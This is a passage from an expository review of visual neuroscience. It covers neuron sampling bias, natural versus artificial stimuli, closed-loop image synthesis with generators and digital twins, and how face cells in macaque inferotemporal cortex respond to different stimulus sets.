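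Olshausen estimates that experimenters have sampled 40% of neurons. They missed 5–10% because their electrical signals are small, another 5–10% because they seemed unresponsive, and 50–60% because they fire rarely. An experimenter who moves an electrode through the cortex listening for spikes tends to stop at cells that fire often. Estimates based on the brain's energy supply suggest that the average cortical neuron fires about once per second or less, yet many studies report higher rates even when nothing is on the screen.

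Olshausen illustrates this bias with an exponential distribution of firing rates. If the mean is 1 spike per second, the share of neurons that fire faster than θ spikes per second is e^(−θ). An experimenter who overlooks every neuron that fires at less than 0.9 spikes per second will miss 59% of the population, and the remaining neurons will average 1.9 spikes per second, nearly twice the true mean.

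For the neurons that physiologists sampled, models typically explained 30–40% of the variance in responses to natural scenes. Multiplying this by the 40% of neurons sampled gives 12–16%, which leaves about 85% unexplained. Olshausen and Field attributed part of this gap to the stimuli. Because V1 neurons are nonlinear, their responses to bars and gratings do not determine their responses to combinations of the two, or to natural scenes. Olshausen adds that even the division into simple and complex cells may result from how experimenters stimulated and classified them.

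The 85% is a rough figure, and it counts every unsampled neuron as completely unexplained. If the quiet neurons behaved like the busy ones, the unexplained share would be 60–70%. The share also depends on whether the variance being explained includes noise, which no model of the stimulus could predict. In another part of the same review, Jack Gallant reports that one model predicted about 20% of the total variance in V1 responses during simulated natural vision, while a later analysis found that a similar model predicted about 40% of the *explainable* variance, which excludes noise. For V4, the corresponding figure was only about 10%.

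Gallant also describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues estimated each V1 neuron's receptive field three times, using rapid sequences of gratings, rapid sequences of natural images, and movies that imitated what a monkey would see while looking around a scene. Each estimate predicted responses to its own kind of stimulus better than responses to the other two. The orientations and sizes of pattern that excited a neuron stayed much the same with gratings and natural images, but the pattern of inhibition and the timing of the responses changed. The gratings had identified fairly well what excites these neurons, but less well what suppresses them.

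### Artificial or natural stimuli?

In December 2005 *Nature Neuroscience* published two essays that drew opposite lessons from this record. In one, *A natural approach to studying vision*, Felsen and Dan (2005) argued for using natural stimuli. They reasoned that to understand how neural circuits process what an animal actually encounters, researchers need to know both the properties of natural stimuli and how neurons respond to them. Dan's part of the Carandini review gives a reason to doubt that simple stimuli are enough. In cat V1, complex cells had similar receptive fields whether the experimenters used natural images or random patterns, but the natural images drove the cells more effectively.

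*In praise of artifice* (Rust and Movshon, 2005) agrees that a good model must predict responses to natural scenes, but argues that natural scenes are not a good way to build one. When a photograph makes a neuron fire, it is hard to tell which of the photograph's many correlated features was responsible, and correcting for the correlations requires assumptions about the computation the experimenter is trying to discover.

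They also explained the poor predictions differently. The models that failed on natural scenes were mostly variants of what they called the old standard model, in which one or two filters feed a simple nonlinearity. Physiologists already knew that this model was incomplete, because experiments with artificial stimuli had shown that V1 neurons adjust their sensitivity to brightness and contrast, adapt to recent stimulation and respond less when a pattern extends beyond the receptive field. A model without these mechanisms would be expected to fail, whatever else V1 does.

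This is a good objection to the 85% figure, since a model can fail even when its ingredients are known. But Rust and Movshon also wrote that nobody had shown a V1 response to natural stimuli that their "new standard model" could not capture. By their own account, nobody could yet fit the complete model to even one cell, so it was untested. They also limited their argument to areas where researchers already have a good model to test. For higher areas with unknown circuitry, they accepted that natural stimuli may be the best or even the only way to begin.

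Later work supports parts of both positions. *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* describes a vision model that needed changes to reproduce masking, the way one pattern makes another harder to see. Simple artificial stimuli revealed the problem, and the corrected model remained competitive on a large database of natural images. A good score on such a database can therefore hide a basic error.

Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg (2019), in *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images*, trained an artificial network to predict how macaque V1 neurons respond to 270 natural images. Across 355 neurons, the average correlation between predicted and measured firing rates was 0.556, where 1 is the best that the noise allows. This corresponds to about 31% of the explainable variance. The network also predicted the responses of neurons without orientation selectivity well, so natural images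 can yield a useful model of cells that tests with bars and gratings fail to describe.

Kindel and colleagues' results also illustrate the sampling problem. They used all 392 neurons that were centred on the images (37 of them to design the network), whereas an earlier analysis of the same recordings used only 207, selected by their responses to visual stimuli. For neurons that fired more than 5 times per second, the correlation rose to 0.69, or about 48% of the explainable variance, so a laboratory that studied only those neurons would overestimate how well its model performs overall.

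### Two larger surveys

In 2020, Saskia de Vries and colleagues at the Allen Institute published a much larger test of the classical descriptions, a survey of nearly 60,000 neurons in six visual areas of the mouse. They used calcium imaging, in which neurons glow more brightly when they are active, so the sample did not depend on an electrode happening to find active cells. The mice saw gratings, patches of noise, photographs and film clips.

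Fewer than one in ten neurons fitted the classical description, a finding Technology Networks reported under the headline *Nine Out of Ten Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way We Thought*. De Vries told the outlet that the earlier studies were not a big mistake, but that the cells they described are a very small fraction of the cortex. The survey sorted neurons by which stimuli evoked reliable responses, and the largest group did not respond reliably to any. The survey shows that the classical description fails for these neurons, but not what should replace it. They may respond to images the survey did not include, or to something non-visual, such as the animal's movements. The proportions may also be different in monkeys, whose visual cortex differs from that of mice.

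A study of macaque V1 used a more specialized set of 9,500 black-and-white patterns. *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* (Wu, Rockwell and colleagues, 2021) describes the set and reanalyses the recordings. The experimenters varied the size and rotation of 138 prototypes to produce 1,600 bars and gratings and 7,900 more complex patterns, including curves, corners, crosses and combinations of these. One monkey saw the full set and another saw half of it.

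A large proportion of the neurons in the upper layers of V1 turned out to be highly selective for particular complex patterns. Experimenters who showed only bars could easily have missed this, because a neuron that prefers a corner may still respond moderately to a bar that lines up with one side of the corner. Even if they rotated the bar in steps of 7.5°, they would get an ordinary orientation tuning curve and classify the neuron as an edge detector.

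Because 83% of the patterns are complex, noise alone would make a complex pattern the apparent favourite of a neuron with no preference 83% of the time. Wu and colleagues provide evidence that does not depend on a single best stimulus. They compared networks that predict each neuron's responses from fixed filters, using either standard orientation filters or more complex shapes learned from natural scenes. The complex filters predicted responses better, especially for neurons that the original study had identified as selective for complex patterns. This supports the original finding, although complex filters also have more chances to improve predictions when most of the test patterns are complex.

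Even this set left many neurons undescribed. Wu and colleagues excluded neurons that responded clearly to fewer than 50 patterns, which reduced the sample from 2,121 to 1,413. Most of the excluded neurons responded weakly to everything in the set. They may respond more strongly to colours, textures or movements, which the black-and-white shapes lacked.

### Tuning curves in a microprocessor

Nobody can check a description of a neuron against a complete account of its circuit, but Jonas and Kording could make that check for transistors in a simulated processor. They ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall!* on the processor and plotted tuning curves by treating each transistor's switching as if it were spiking. Some transistors seemed tuned to pixel brightness, and they could check that description against the full circuit.

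These transistors store and combine bits while the processor carries out instructions, and a separate chip in the game console draws the picture. Jonas and Kording suggest the tuning probably reflects differences between game stages, which would make it another case of two properties that vary together.

A transistor could appear to respond to pixel brightness when its activity depends only on the stage of a game. Suppose a game spends half its time in a stage where 80% of pixels are bright and half in a stage where 20% are. A transistor involved in addition switches on 10 times per millisecond in the bright stage, which needs more arithmetic, and twice per millisecond in the dark one. Bright pixels come from the bright stage 80% of the time, so the average rate for bright pixels is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 times per millisecond. For dark pixels it is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. The transistor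 appears to respond more than twice as strongly to bright pixels, although within either stage its rate is the same for both. An engineer can check this by analysing each stage separately, but a physiologist recording from a neuron would first have to suspect that something like a stage exists.

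## Letting the neuron guide the search for its own stimulus

An experimenter who picks stimuli by hand can test only the ones they think of. In *closed-loop synthesis*, a computer scores a batch of images by how strongly a unit responds to them, then uses the scores to make the next batch. Charles Connor's laboratory pioneered the approach in monkeys, and Ponce and colleagues extended it with XDream, a system that can produce a far wider range of images. The experimenter no longer has to guess which images the unit responds to most, but still decides how the computer makes and scores the images, and both decisions affect what the search finds.

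### The XDream loop

Randomly changing an image's pixels mostly produces visual noise, so XDream changes *image codes* instead. An image code is a list of 4,096 numbers that a *generator* turns into a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels. XDream's generator is a neural network that other researchers had trained on more than a million photographs. A small change to a code usually makes a small change to the image, so a search can improve the image gradually.

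Each experiment followed these steps:

1. Start with 40 codes that produce blurred grey textures.
2. Show each image for a tenth of a second while the monkey looks at a fixed spot. The image's score is the neuron's firing rate between 70 and 200 milliseconds after the image appears, minus the background rate.
3. Keep the 10 codes with the highest scores.
4. Breed 30 new codes. Each has two parents, and codes with higher scores are more likely to become parents. About three quarters of the numbers come from one parent and the rest from the other, and about a quarter of them then change at random.
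5. Repeat with the new set of 40 for up to 250 generations, which takes one to three hours.

The ten retained images appeared again in the next generation, so an image that scored well only because of noise would probably drop out. The experimenters also mixed 40 reference images into each generation, including faces, body parts, places and line drawings. If the neuron had become more active overall during the session, its responses to the reference images would have risen too.

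Ponce and colleagues checked the method in V1, where gratings give an independent measure of what a site prefers. In six searches, they compared the site's tuning to gratings with the orientations in the part of the evolved image that fell on its receptive field. The average correlation was 0.59, compared with 0.01 when they shuffled the data. The search can therefore recover a preference that physiologists already know how to measure.

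### What the evolved images showed

Repeated searches guided by one neuron in posterior IT produced a brown shape topped by a smaller pink or brown region with dark spots. Over one search, the neuron's response to the synthetic images rose by about 52 spikes per second, while its response to the reference images fell by about 16. Two days later, the experimenters tested the neuron with 2,550 natural images. Of the ten that evoked the strongest responses, five showed the head and torso of a monkey, which the evolved shape loosely resembles.

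Ponce and colleagues ran 46 searches in the IT cortex of six monkeys. The response to synthetic images changed significantly in 45 of the searches, and the average increase ranged from 25 to 84 spikes per second across animals. The strongest response to any evolved image differed significantly from the strongest response to any reference image in 25 searches, and the evolved image drew the stronger response in 24 of those.

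In the other 22 searches, the evolved images did not clearly do better than the natural ones. The comparison also depends on the reference set, which had 2,550 images in some experiments and only 108 in others. Beating 108 images is much weaker evidence that a stimulus is unusually good. In the one search where the natural images did better, the site responded most to photographs of a familiar animal-care worker in a protective mask and gown. The difference was only four spikes per second, and the evolved images somewhat resembled the photographs.

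The experimenters tested whether an evolved image reveals anything general about a neuron's tuning, which a strong response alone doesn't show. They used an artificial vision network to find photographs that were similar to an evolved image, unlike it or in between. The neurons responded more to the similar photographs than to the others, though less than to the evolved image. The evolved image therefore helped predict responses to pictures that weren't used in the search.

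Some features of the evolved images came from the generator. Several images had a patch with a characteristic shape to the right of centre. Ponce and colleagues recognized it as a known fault of the generator because it also appeared in the same place in simulated searches. A less conspicuous fault could easily be mistaken for a preference of the neuron.

### Searching a model of the neuron

Each XDream search takes hours of recording. An alternative is to record responses to a large set of images, fit a *digital twin* that predicts them, and run the search on the twin. A computer can then test millions of images without further recording.

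A typical twin has two parts. A *core*, shared by all the recorded neurons, turns an image x into a list of features φ(x). A *readout* for each neuron then combines these features into a predicted response, in the simplest case

r̂(x) = w · φ(x) + b.

To fit the twin, the experimenter adjusts the weights w and the constant b, and often the core too, until the predictions closely match the recorded responses, then tests the twin on images left out of the fitting. The animal sees each of these images several times, so that averaging the responses removes much of the noise.

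To find the twin's preferred stimulus, the computer starts with a random image and calculates how changing each pixel would affect the predicted response. It then adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise the prediction, and repeats both steps until the prediction stops rising. The experimenter still has to show the image to the real neuron to test whether it responds as predicted.

In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most* (2019), Walker and Sinz completed this loop in mouse V1. On the first day they recorded responses to 5,000 natural images, plus 100 test images shown ten times each. Their twin also accounted for the animal's eye position, pupil size and running, and it reached 78% of the accuracy that the noise allowed. They synthesized a best image for each of 150 neurons per mouse and showed them to the same neurons on later days.

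Standard models of V1 predict that the best image is a Gabor pattern, a patch of parallel light and dark stripes that fades out at the edges. Many of the synthesized images instead had sharp corners, checkerboards, irregular dots or curved strokes. In one mouse, Walker and Sinz compared each neuron's synthesized image with the best Gabor they could find for it using the twin. Of 150 neurons, 131 responded more strongly to the synthesized image, 93 of them significantly, and only two responded significantly more to the Gabor.

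This is good evidence that Gabors are not the ideal stimulus for those neurons, because it comes from the neurons themselves. The finding applies to neurons that respond reliably and that the twin predicts well, because Walker and Sinz selected for both. It may not hold in monkeys. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, built twins of neurons in macaque V1 and obtained mostly edges and gratings. The species may really differ, but the macaque twins used only the first layer of an artificial vision network as their core, which may have made complex patterns harder to represent.

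### When a twin leaves its training images behind

The synthesized image usually looks unlike anything in the set used to fit the twin, so the search relies on the twin where its predictions are least certain. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) measured this problem in V4. They matched recorded neurons to an artificial network trained to recognize objects, then used the network to design images that would drive chosen neurons. According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, these images evoked about 40% more activity on average than natural images. The model could therefore find strong stimuli, but its predictions were only about 54% accurate for synthetic images, compared with nearly 90% for natural ones.

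Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, examined the gap neuron by neuron, using V4 recordings from three macaques. They fitted models to responses to rendered objects on photographic backgrounds. With one widely used network as the core, the correlation between predicted and recorded responses exceeded 0.6 at 85% of sites for more images of this kind, but at only 38% for synthetic patterns. Fitting the model to the synthetic patterns instead improved its predictions for those patterns but left it very poor at predicting responses to the object images. The network's features could describe the neurons' responses to either set, though each set led to different weights.

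Showing the final image to the neuron catches only some of these errors. For the earlier unit that computes f(x) = x², the straight line fitted to stimuli centred on +1 is r̂(x) = 2x − 0.75. If this line is the twin and x can range from −2 to 2, the search will choose x = 2. The unit's response there is 4, above the predicted 3.25, so the test appears to succeed. The unit would respond just as strongly at x = −2, but the search never proposes that stimulus because the twin predicts −4.75 there. Testing the chosen image can confirm that it is a strong stimulus, but it doesn't rule out other strong stimuli that the search missed.

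Ponce and colleagues compared the two approaches at two sites in one monkey. They fitted a model to responses to natural images and used it to synthesize new images in several ways. The images evolved by XDream drove the sites more strongly than the synthesized images did. The model underestimated responses to the evolved images and overestimated responses to the synthesized ones. It was a simple linear readout from a single layer of an existing network, so the result is little evidence of how well the best twin could do. But it does show that predicting responses to natural images reasonably well does not guarantee a good search.

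The need for an accurate twin also narrows the sample of neurons. Karantzas and colleagues kept only neurons whose predicted responses correlated above 0.4 with their average recorded responses, which left 98% of their V1 neurons but only 52% of their V4 neurons. Conclusions about V4 from these twins therefore leave out almost half of the recorded neurons, possibly including those with the most complex tuning.

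### Two generators, two stimulus sets

XDream scores every image by the real neuron's response, so it avoids the errors of a twin, but it can find only images that its generator can make. Wang and Ponce tested how much this limit matters by running two searches at once on the same recording site, each with a different generator.

One was DeePSim, the generator used in XDream. According to *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, it can combine contours, spots, colours and textures in a vast number of ways, producing many images that resemble objects or their parts and others that resemble no particular object. Wang and Ponce treat it as the texture-like generator because most of its images contain no whole object. The other, BigGAN, makes realistic pictures centred on an object. Half of the 256 numbers in its code control the object's category, and the other half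 control details such as pose and size. When Wang and Ponce used each generator to reproduce random photographs, DeePSim's copies were much more faithful, while BigGAN tended to produce an object whatever the target.

They collected 170 paired searches from two monkeys and kept 154 after excluding unstable or short ones. They mixed images from both generators at random so that changes in the recording would affect both equally. A search counted as successful if the firing rate in two consecutive batches rose significantly above the rate in the first two.

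| Area | Successful texture-like searches (DeePSim) | Successful object-like searches (BigGAN) |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

Every V1 site successfully guided a search with DeePSim, but a laboratory that had only BigGAN could have concluded that the same sites had no stimulus preference to find.

The counts slightly exaggerate the contrast because they are based on a strict threshold of P < 0.01. At P < 0.05, two of the ten object-like searches in V1 also succeed. The object-like images also evoked stronger responses at the start, which left less room for improvement. But this can't explain the whole difference, because by the end the texture-like images evoked stronger responses in both V1 and V4. In posterior IT the final responses were about equal.

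BigGAN may also be harder to steer. Wang and Ponce argue that this would have put it at a disadvantage in every area, but the disadvantage disappeared in posterior IT. This is a reasonable argument against steering as the full explanation, though steering could still matter more for some kinds of tuning than for others. The generators differ in architecture, training and the features they represent, and the experiment does not show which difference matters.

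When Wang and Ponce ran the same paired searches on units in artificial vision networks, DeePSim, the texture-like generator, produced higher activations in every layer. The gap was smaller in the final layer, whose units stand for object categories, than in earlier layers. Someone relying on these tests would therefore have wrongly predicted that DeePSim would also evoke stronger responses in posterior IT.

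The scoring window also matters, because posterior IT neurons respond more to textures at first and more to objects later. The shift came between 90 and 110 milliseconds after stimulus onset, so a search that scored only the early spikes would probably have favoured textures.

### One neuron, two different pictures

Paired searches on the same site often ended with two pictures that looked nothing alike overall. At one site in posterior IT, the DeePSim search converged on a brown curved surface and the BigGAN search on a bird standing in grass, and the two pictures evoked similar firing rates. An experimenter who had seen only the second picture might reasonably have called this a bird site. Comparing the two suggests that the site responds to a smaller feature, the curved edge that forms the bird's neck. At another site, one search produced a dark rounded object and the other a jumble of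 colours, but both pictures had an orange-red spot in the same place.

Wang and Ponce looked for such shared motifs across the whole sample. They divided the images into a 13-by-13 grid and measured how well the visual features at each position predicted a site's responses. The resulting maps were more similar between the two searches at the same site (median correlation 0.13) than between searches at different sites (0.004). Part of this similarity may arise because a site has the same receptive field in both searches.

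Comparing the pictures' visual features is more informative about what the site prefers. The similarity between the two final pictures, measured with an artificial network, averaged 0.414 for the same site and 0.397 for different sites. This difference is statistically reliable but very small. It supports their conclusion that many sites respond to local motifs, but it doesn't rule out that some respond to several unrelated things. Wang and Ponce accept that this may still happen at some moments in the response.

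Even so, using two generators makes a description of a neuron easier to test. If a bird and a brown surface evoke the same response, "bird" is too specific. The experimenter could then show the curved edge alone and the bird without it.

### Tuning near a peak and far from one

The end point of a search also affects the shape of the tuning curves measured around it. Wang and Ponce took the final BigGAN code z* from a search and changed it step by step along a fixed direction v. If G is the generator and f the neuron's response to an image, the tuning curve along that direction is

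r(α) = f(G(z* + αv)),

where α is the distance moved, forwards or backwards. They measured about 1,100 such curves in four monkeys and classified the 445 along which the response changed significantly.

After successful searches, 52% of these curves were bell-shaped and 12% were ramps that only rose or only fell. After unsuccessful searches, 25% were bell-shaped and 36% were ramps. The rest had other shapes.

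A neuron with a bell-shaped tuning curve can appear to have a ramp-shaped one if the stimuli cover only one side of the peak. Suppose a neuron fires at 50 × e^(−d²/2) spikes per second, where d is the stimulus's position relative to the peak. Sampling at d = −1, 0 and 1 gives about 30, 50 and 30 spikes per second, which looks like a bell, while sampling at d = 1, 2 and 3 gives about 30, 7 and 1, which looks like a ramp.

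This matters because physiologists often treat bells and ramps as different coding schemes. A bell suggests that the neuron is tuned to a particular value of a property, and a ramp suggests that it signals how much of the property is present. Other researchers had reported ramps in face cells. Wang and Ponce's results make it worth checking whether those ramps are parts of bells, but do not show that they are.

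### Other peaks and invariances

A search that ends at a peak has found one set of features that drives the neuron well, but there may be others. Xiao and Kreiman (2020) tested this possibility in *XDream* on artificial units, which they could search repeatedly without noise. For each unit, they started the search from ten more sets of random codes. The final activations usually differed by less than 10%, but the images differed in their details.

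Xiao and Kreiman then took the codes of two final images for the same unit and generated images from points between them. In the later layers, the image halfway between activated the unit less than either end point. The unit could have separate peaks, or the effective images could form a continuous but curved set. For example, if a unit responds equally strongly to every point on a circle but weakly inside it, the midpoint between two opposite points will be a poor stimulus, even though the response stays high along the circle from one point to the other.

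A single best image doesn't show a unit's *invariances*, the changes to the image that leave the response high. For example, V1's complex cells respond about equally wherever a pattern's light and dark stripes fall. A search on one of these cells will return an image with the stripes in one position, and an experimenter could mistake that position for part of the cell's preference.

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, used digital twins to search for invariances. For each neuron, they synthesized 20 images that were as different from one another as possible but were each predicted to evoke at least 85% of the response to the best image. When they showed the images to eight mice, the measured responses of 500 neurons averaged 75% of the response to the best image, somewhat lower than predicted but still strong.

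For many neurons, the 20 images revealed a receptive field in two parts. The neuron required a fixed pattern in one part, but in the other it responded well to different pieces of the same texture, as if the texture could slide around behind a window. The best image contains only one of these pieces, so it doesn't show that the others work too.

The neurons tolerated particular kinds of change to the best image, not small changes in general. Ding and colleagues tested this with control images that were closer to the best image, pixel by pixel, than any of the 20. Random changes of this size gave only 55% of the average response to the 20 images, and natural image patches gave 63%. The search can find only variations that the twin predicts will work, so a neuron may tolerate others.

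### Features that suppress a neuron

A search for the strongest response also misses features that make a neuron fire less. If the neuron is silent between stimuli, a suppressing feature shown alone has the same effect on its firing as an irrelevant one, because the firing rate cannot fall below zero. To detect the suppression, the experimenter has to add the feature to a stimulus that drives the neuron. Physiologists used this method in V1 to discover that a cell responds less to a grating at its preferred orientation when a second grating crosses it at right angles.

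Many neurons fire steadily even when the animal sees only a grey screen, which makes suppression easier to see. Karantzas and colleagues used their digital twins of V1 and V4 neurons to predict responses to 1.2 million photographs, then examined the photographs with the highest and lowest predicted responses. They focused on neurons with graded responses, which tended to have higher background firing rates. They also synthesized images by adjusting pixels to lower the predicted response instead of raising it.

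The images predicted to evoke the weakest responses had as much in common with one another as those predicted to evoke the strongest. A V4 neuron might respond strongly to one combination of contour, colour and texture, and fall below its background rate for another. In V1, the suppressing images differed from the preferred ones in spacing and texture as well as orientation, so they were not just the preferred pattern rotated by 90 degrees. Karantzas and colleagues call this *dual-feature selectivity* and also found it in the visual cortex of mice.

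To test whether a V4 neuron's most and least activating images both matter for its responses to ordinary images, they scored photographs by their similarity to each. For neurons with graded responses, the two scores together explained an average of 23% of the variation in predicted responses. Replacing both reference images with random ones reduced this to 4%. Replacing only the least activating image also made the predictions significantly worse. Two images therefore summarize these neurons better than one, though they leave most of the variation unexplained.

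The evidence for suppression is less direct than the evidence for strong stimuli. Karantzas and colleagues checked the twins against recorded responses to 75 test photographs in V1 and 150 in V4. For neurons with graded responses, the photograph predicted to evoke the weakest response usually lowered firing below the background rate. Independently trained twins also agreed about which images were most and least effective. But most of the analysis rests on predicted responses, and the experimenters matched images for overall contrast in a way that does not fully equate their effect on nonlinear cells. Showing the synthesized suppressing images to the same neurons, alone and on top of a preferred stimulus, would be a stronger test.

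## Face cells tested with different stimulus sets

Physiologists call a neuron a *face cell* if it responds more strongly to faces than to other objects. In macaques, many of these cells cluster in *face patches*, small areas of IT that experimenters locate with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow. Physiologists have studied face cells for more than forty years and still disagree about what the cells encode, in large part because they tested them with different images.

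### Selective compared with what?

The usual measure is the *face selectivity index*,

FSI = (R_face − R_object) / (R_face + R_object),

where R_face and R_object are the cell's average responses to the faces and the objects in the set. An index of 0 means that the two averages are equal, and 1/3 means that the response to faces is twice as strong. If the objects evoke no response, the index is 1.

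The index depends on which objects the experimenter includes. Face cells often respond somewhat to round things such as clocks and fruit. Suppose a cell fires at 30 spikes per second for faces, 15 for round objects and 3 for angular ones such as chairs. Its index is 0.82 against angular objects alone and 0.33 against round objects alone. If the set has three round objects for every angular one, the index is 0.43, so a laboratory that requires at least 0.5 would not count this as a face cell.

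*The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* (Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone, 2020) reports average indices for the middle lateral face patch (ML) in two monkeys. In one monkey, the average was 0.63 for faces compared with non-face images and 0.77 for faces compared with bodies. In the other monkey, the averages were 0.64 and 0.60.

Laboratories also choose different comparison sets. *Color Tuning of Face-Selective Neurons in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex* counts a cell as face-selective if it responds at least twice as strongly to faces as to bodies and fruits (an index of 1/3). *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas* uses almost the same threshold but compares 16 faces with 80 objects. A cell that responds well to round things could fail the first test, which includes fruits, and pass the second.

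The index can also exceed 1. Experimenters usually subtract the background firing rate, so R_object is negative if the objects suppress the cell. If faces raise a cell's firing by 20 spikes per second and objects lower it by 2, the index is 1.22. If objects lower it by 18, the index is 19, although the response to faces is the same. Some laboratories instead use d′, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of responses within each category. This avoids the problem with negative responses, but d′ still depends on the choice of objects, which affects both the average and the spread.

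### Strong responses to images that don't look like faces

A high index shows that faces drive a cell better than the objects tested, but other images might drive it just as well. *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features* (Bardon, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) used XDream, whose generator is not limited to realistic objects, to search for such images. One cell in ML had an index of 1.18. It fired at 26 spikes per second above background for human faces and 18 for monkey faces, while objects lowered its firing by about 4. Images evolved using its responses drove it at 64 spikes per second. Across all the face cells, evolved images were about as effective as photographs of faces.

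Bardon and colleagues then asked people what they saw in 39 images evolved using the responses of face cells and 47 evolved using the responses of cells that preferred objects. The example cell's image was one of the more face-like ones. When people described it in one word, 19% of the answers were "face" and 16% were "monkey". Across all 39 face-cell images, 14% of the answers were "monkey" and only 4% were "face", whereas 86% of the answers for photographs of chairs were "chair".

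The one-word test understates how often people see a face, because participants usually described photographs of faces with words such as "woman" or "girl". The researchers therefore also asked them whether each image contained a face and how face-like it was on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Images | Share of "yes, there is a face" answers | Average face-likeness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
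| The generator's copies of face photographs | 84% | 3.1 |
| Images evolved by face cells | 19% | 1.6 |
| Images evolved by cells that preferred objects | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of objects | 5% | 1.2 |

People saw a face in most of the generator's copies, so its unrealistic style can't fully explain why they rarely saw one in the evolved images.

Bardon and colleagues conclude that face cells respond to visual features that are common in faces but can also occur elsewhere. They criticize *word models*, which describe a cell's tuning with the name of a category, because such models are ambiguous and therefore hard to define formally or disprove. For example, it is unclear whether a "face" cell should respond to a jack-o'-lantern. In *Face Neurons Encode More Than Just Faces*, Bardon makes the idea of tuning to a category easier to test by imagining a "tennis neuron" that would respond to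 both a racket and a ball, which look different, but not to a lemon, which looks like the ball.

The evolved images are counterexamples to the idea that face cells measure resemblance to a face, since they evoked strong responses but people rated them as low in resemblance. An experimenter with only the 131 reference photographs could reasonably have accepted that idea. Across those photographs, face cells tended to fire more for images that people rated as more face-like, with an average correlation of 0.44. This relationship was stronger in more face-selective cells, even among photographs of objects.

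The comparison is between monkey neurons and human judgments, which is a weakness because monkeys may find these images more or less face-like than people do. Bardon and colleagues acknowledge that the cells may still help the animal detect faces, which only an intervention could test.

### Bodies, masks and illusory faces

Experimenters usually show isolated objects at the centre of the monkey's gaze. When Arcaro and colleagues did this, the cells they recorded in ML responded only weakly to bodies. They then showed large photographs of scenes in many positions, so that a different part of the scene fell on the cells' receptive fields each time. The cells responded to where a face should have been, even when a mask, a basket or a paper bag covered it. These responses began roughly 30–40 milliseconds later than responses to visible faces.

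To check whether the body was responsible, Arcaro and colleagues edited scenes so that the same object appeared twice, once above a body and once elsewhere. The cells responded more to the object above the body. In another test, objects that did not activate the cells on their own did so when a body was underneath.

A body made no difference to the response when the face was clearly visible. An experimenter who tested only visible faces, with and without bodies, would have concluded that bodies don't matter to these cells. The usual test with isolated bodies could also miss the body's effect, because it puts the body where the face would normally be. Neither the label "face" nor a list of facial features describes a cell that responds to a paper bag above a pair of shoulders.

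In *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues analyzed how cells in and around macaque face patches responded to hundreds of objects. A cell's graded responses to non-face objects predicted how face-selective it was. Colour and simple shape properties could not account for this relationship.

Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024), in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, used pictures of objects in which people see an illusory face (*face pareidolia*). They recorded from central and anterior IT in eight monkeys. Face cells responded more to 100 of these pictures than to 100 pictures of the same kinds of object without the illusion. This difference alone does not show that the cells respond to the illusory face as a whole.

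But Sharma and colleagues found that people's ratings of how easily they could see a face explained about 0% of the variation in face cells' responses to illusory faces in central IT, and about 2% in anterior IT. The correlation of 0.44 that Bardon and colleagues found corresponds to about a fifth of the variation. Part of this gap probably comes from the stimulus sets, because Bardon and colleagues used photographs ranging from objects to real faces, while Sharma and colleagues compared illusory faces only.

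Sharma and colleagues also cut the images into quarters and shuffled them, and people's average rating fell from 7.2 to 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 10. The preference for illusory faces over matched objects, measured as d′, fell to 15% of its original size in human ratings, 37% in central IT cells and 57% in anterior IT cells. The quarters that contained the "eyes" explained most of the cells' preference. When the experimenters showed these quarters one at a time and added up the responses, the preference was still 75% of its original size in central IT and 78% in anterior IT, but about 16% in people.

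The "eyes" in images of illusory faces are ordinary object parts, such as dark holes in a belt, and the cells' tuning to ordinary objects predicted their preference for these images. Sharma and colleagues fitted a model of each recording site using only images with no real or illusory face. The correlation between predicted and measured preference for illusory faces was 0.71 in central IT and 0.76 in anterior IT.

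Illusory faces may be less informative about human face-selective areas. *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings* reports that 753 recording sites across 44 patients distinguished human faces from objects, but only 162 of those sites also distinguished face-like objects from other objects.

### A neural code that changes within a tenth of a second

These results suggest that a face cell might measure the same features in every image and respond strongly to faces because faces contain many of them. In the simplest version of this theory, the response is a weighted sum of image features, like the readout of a digital twin. The weights define a direction in feature space, which physiologists call the cell's *preferred axis*. If a face cell has only one axis, the axis fitted to its responses to objects should also predict its responses to faces.

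In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in macaque face patches with 1,525 photographs of faces and 1,392 of objects. They passed the images through AlexNet, an artificial network trained to classify objects, and reduced its activations to 60 features per image. For each cell, they fitted one axis in this feature space to its responses to objects and another to its responses to faces.

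The object axes consistently pointed towards the region of feature space where faces lie, but the face axes pointed in many directions. An axis fitted to objects could not predict how a cell's responses varied among faces, and an axis fitted to faces could not predict responses to objects. This is compatible with what Vinken and colleagues found, because an axis that points towards faces correctly predicts that a cell will respond more to faces than to objects, even if it can't predict which face will drive the cell most strongly.

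A cell with different axes for faces and objects could still use a single code. Faces and objects occupy different regions of feature space, and a fixed curved function can slope in opposite directions in two regions, as in the earlier unit that computes x². As a control, Shi and colleagues ran the same analysis on the 126 most face-selective units in the AlexNet layer that supplied the features. Each of these artificial units has a single axis by construction, and its face and object axes were correlated. The analysis therefore doesn't produce unrelated axes just because the two sets of images differ. But these units respond almost linearly to the features, so the control cannot rule out a fixed curved function in the real cells.

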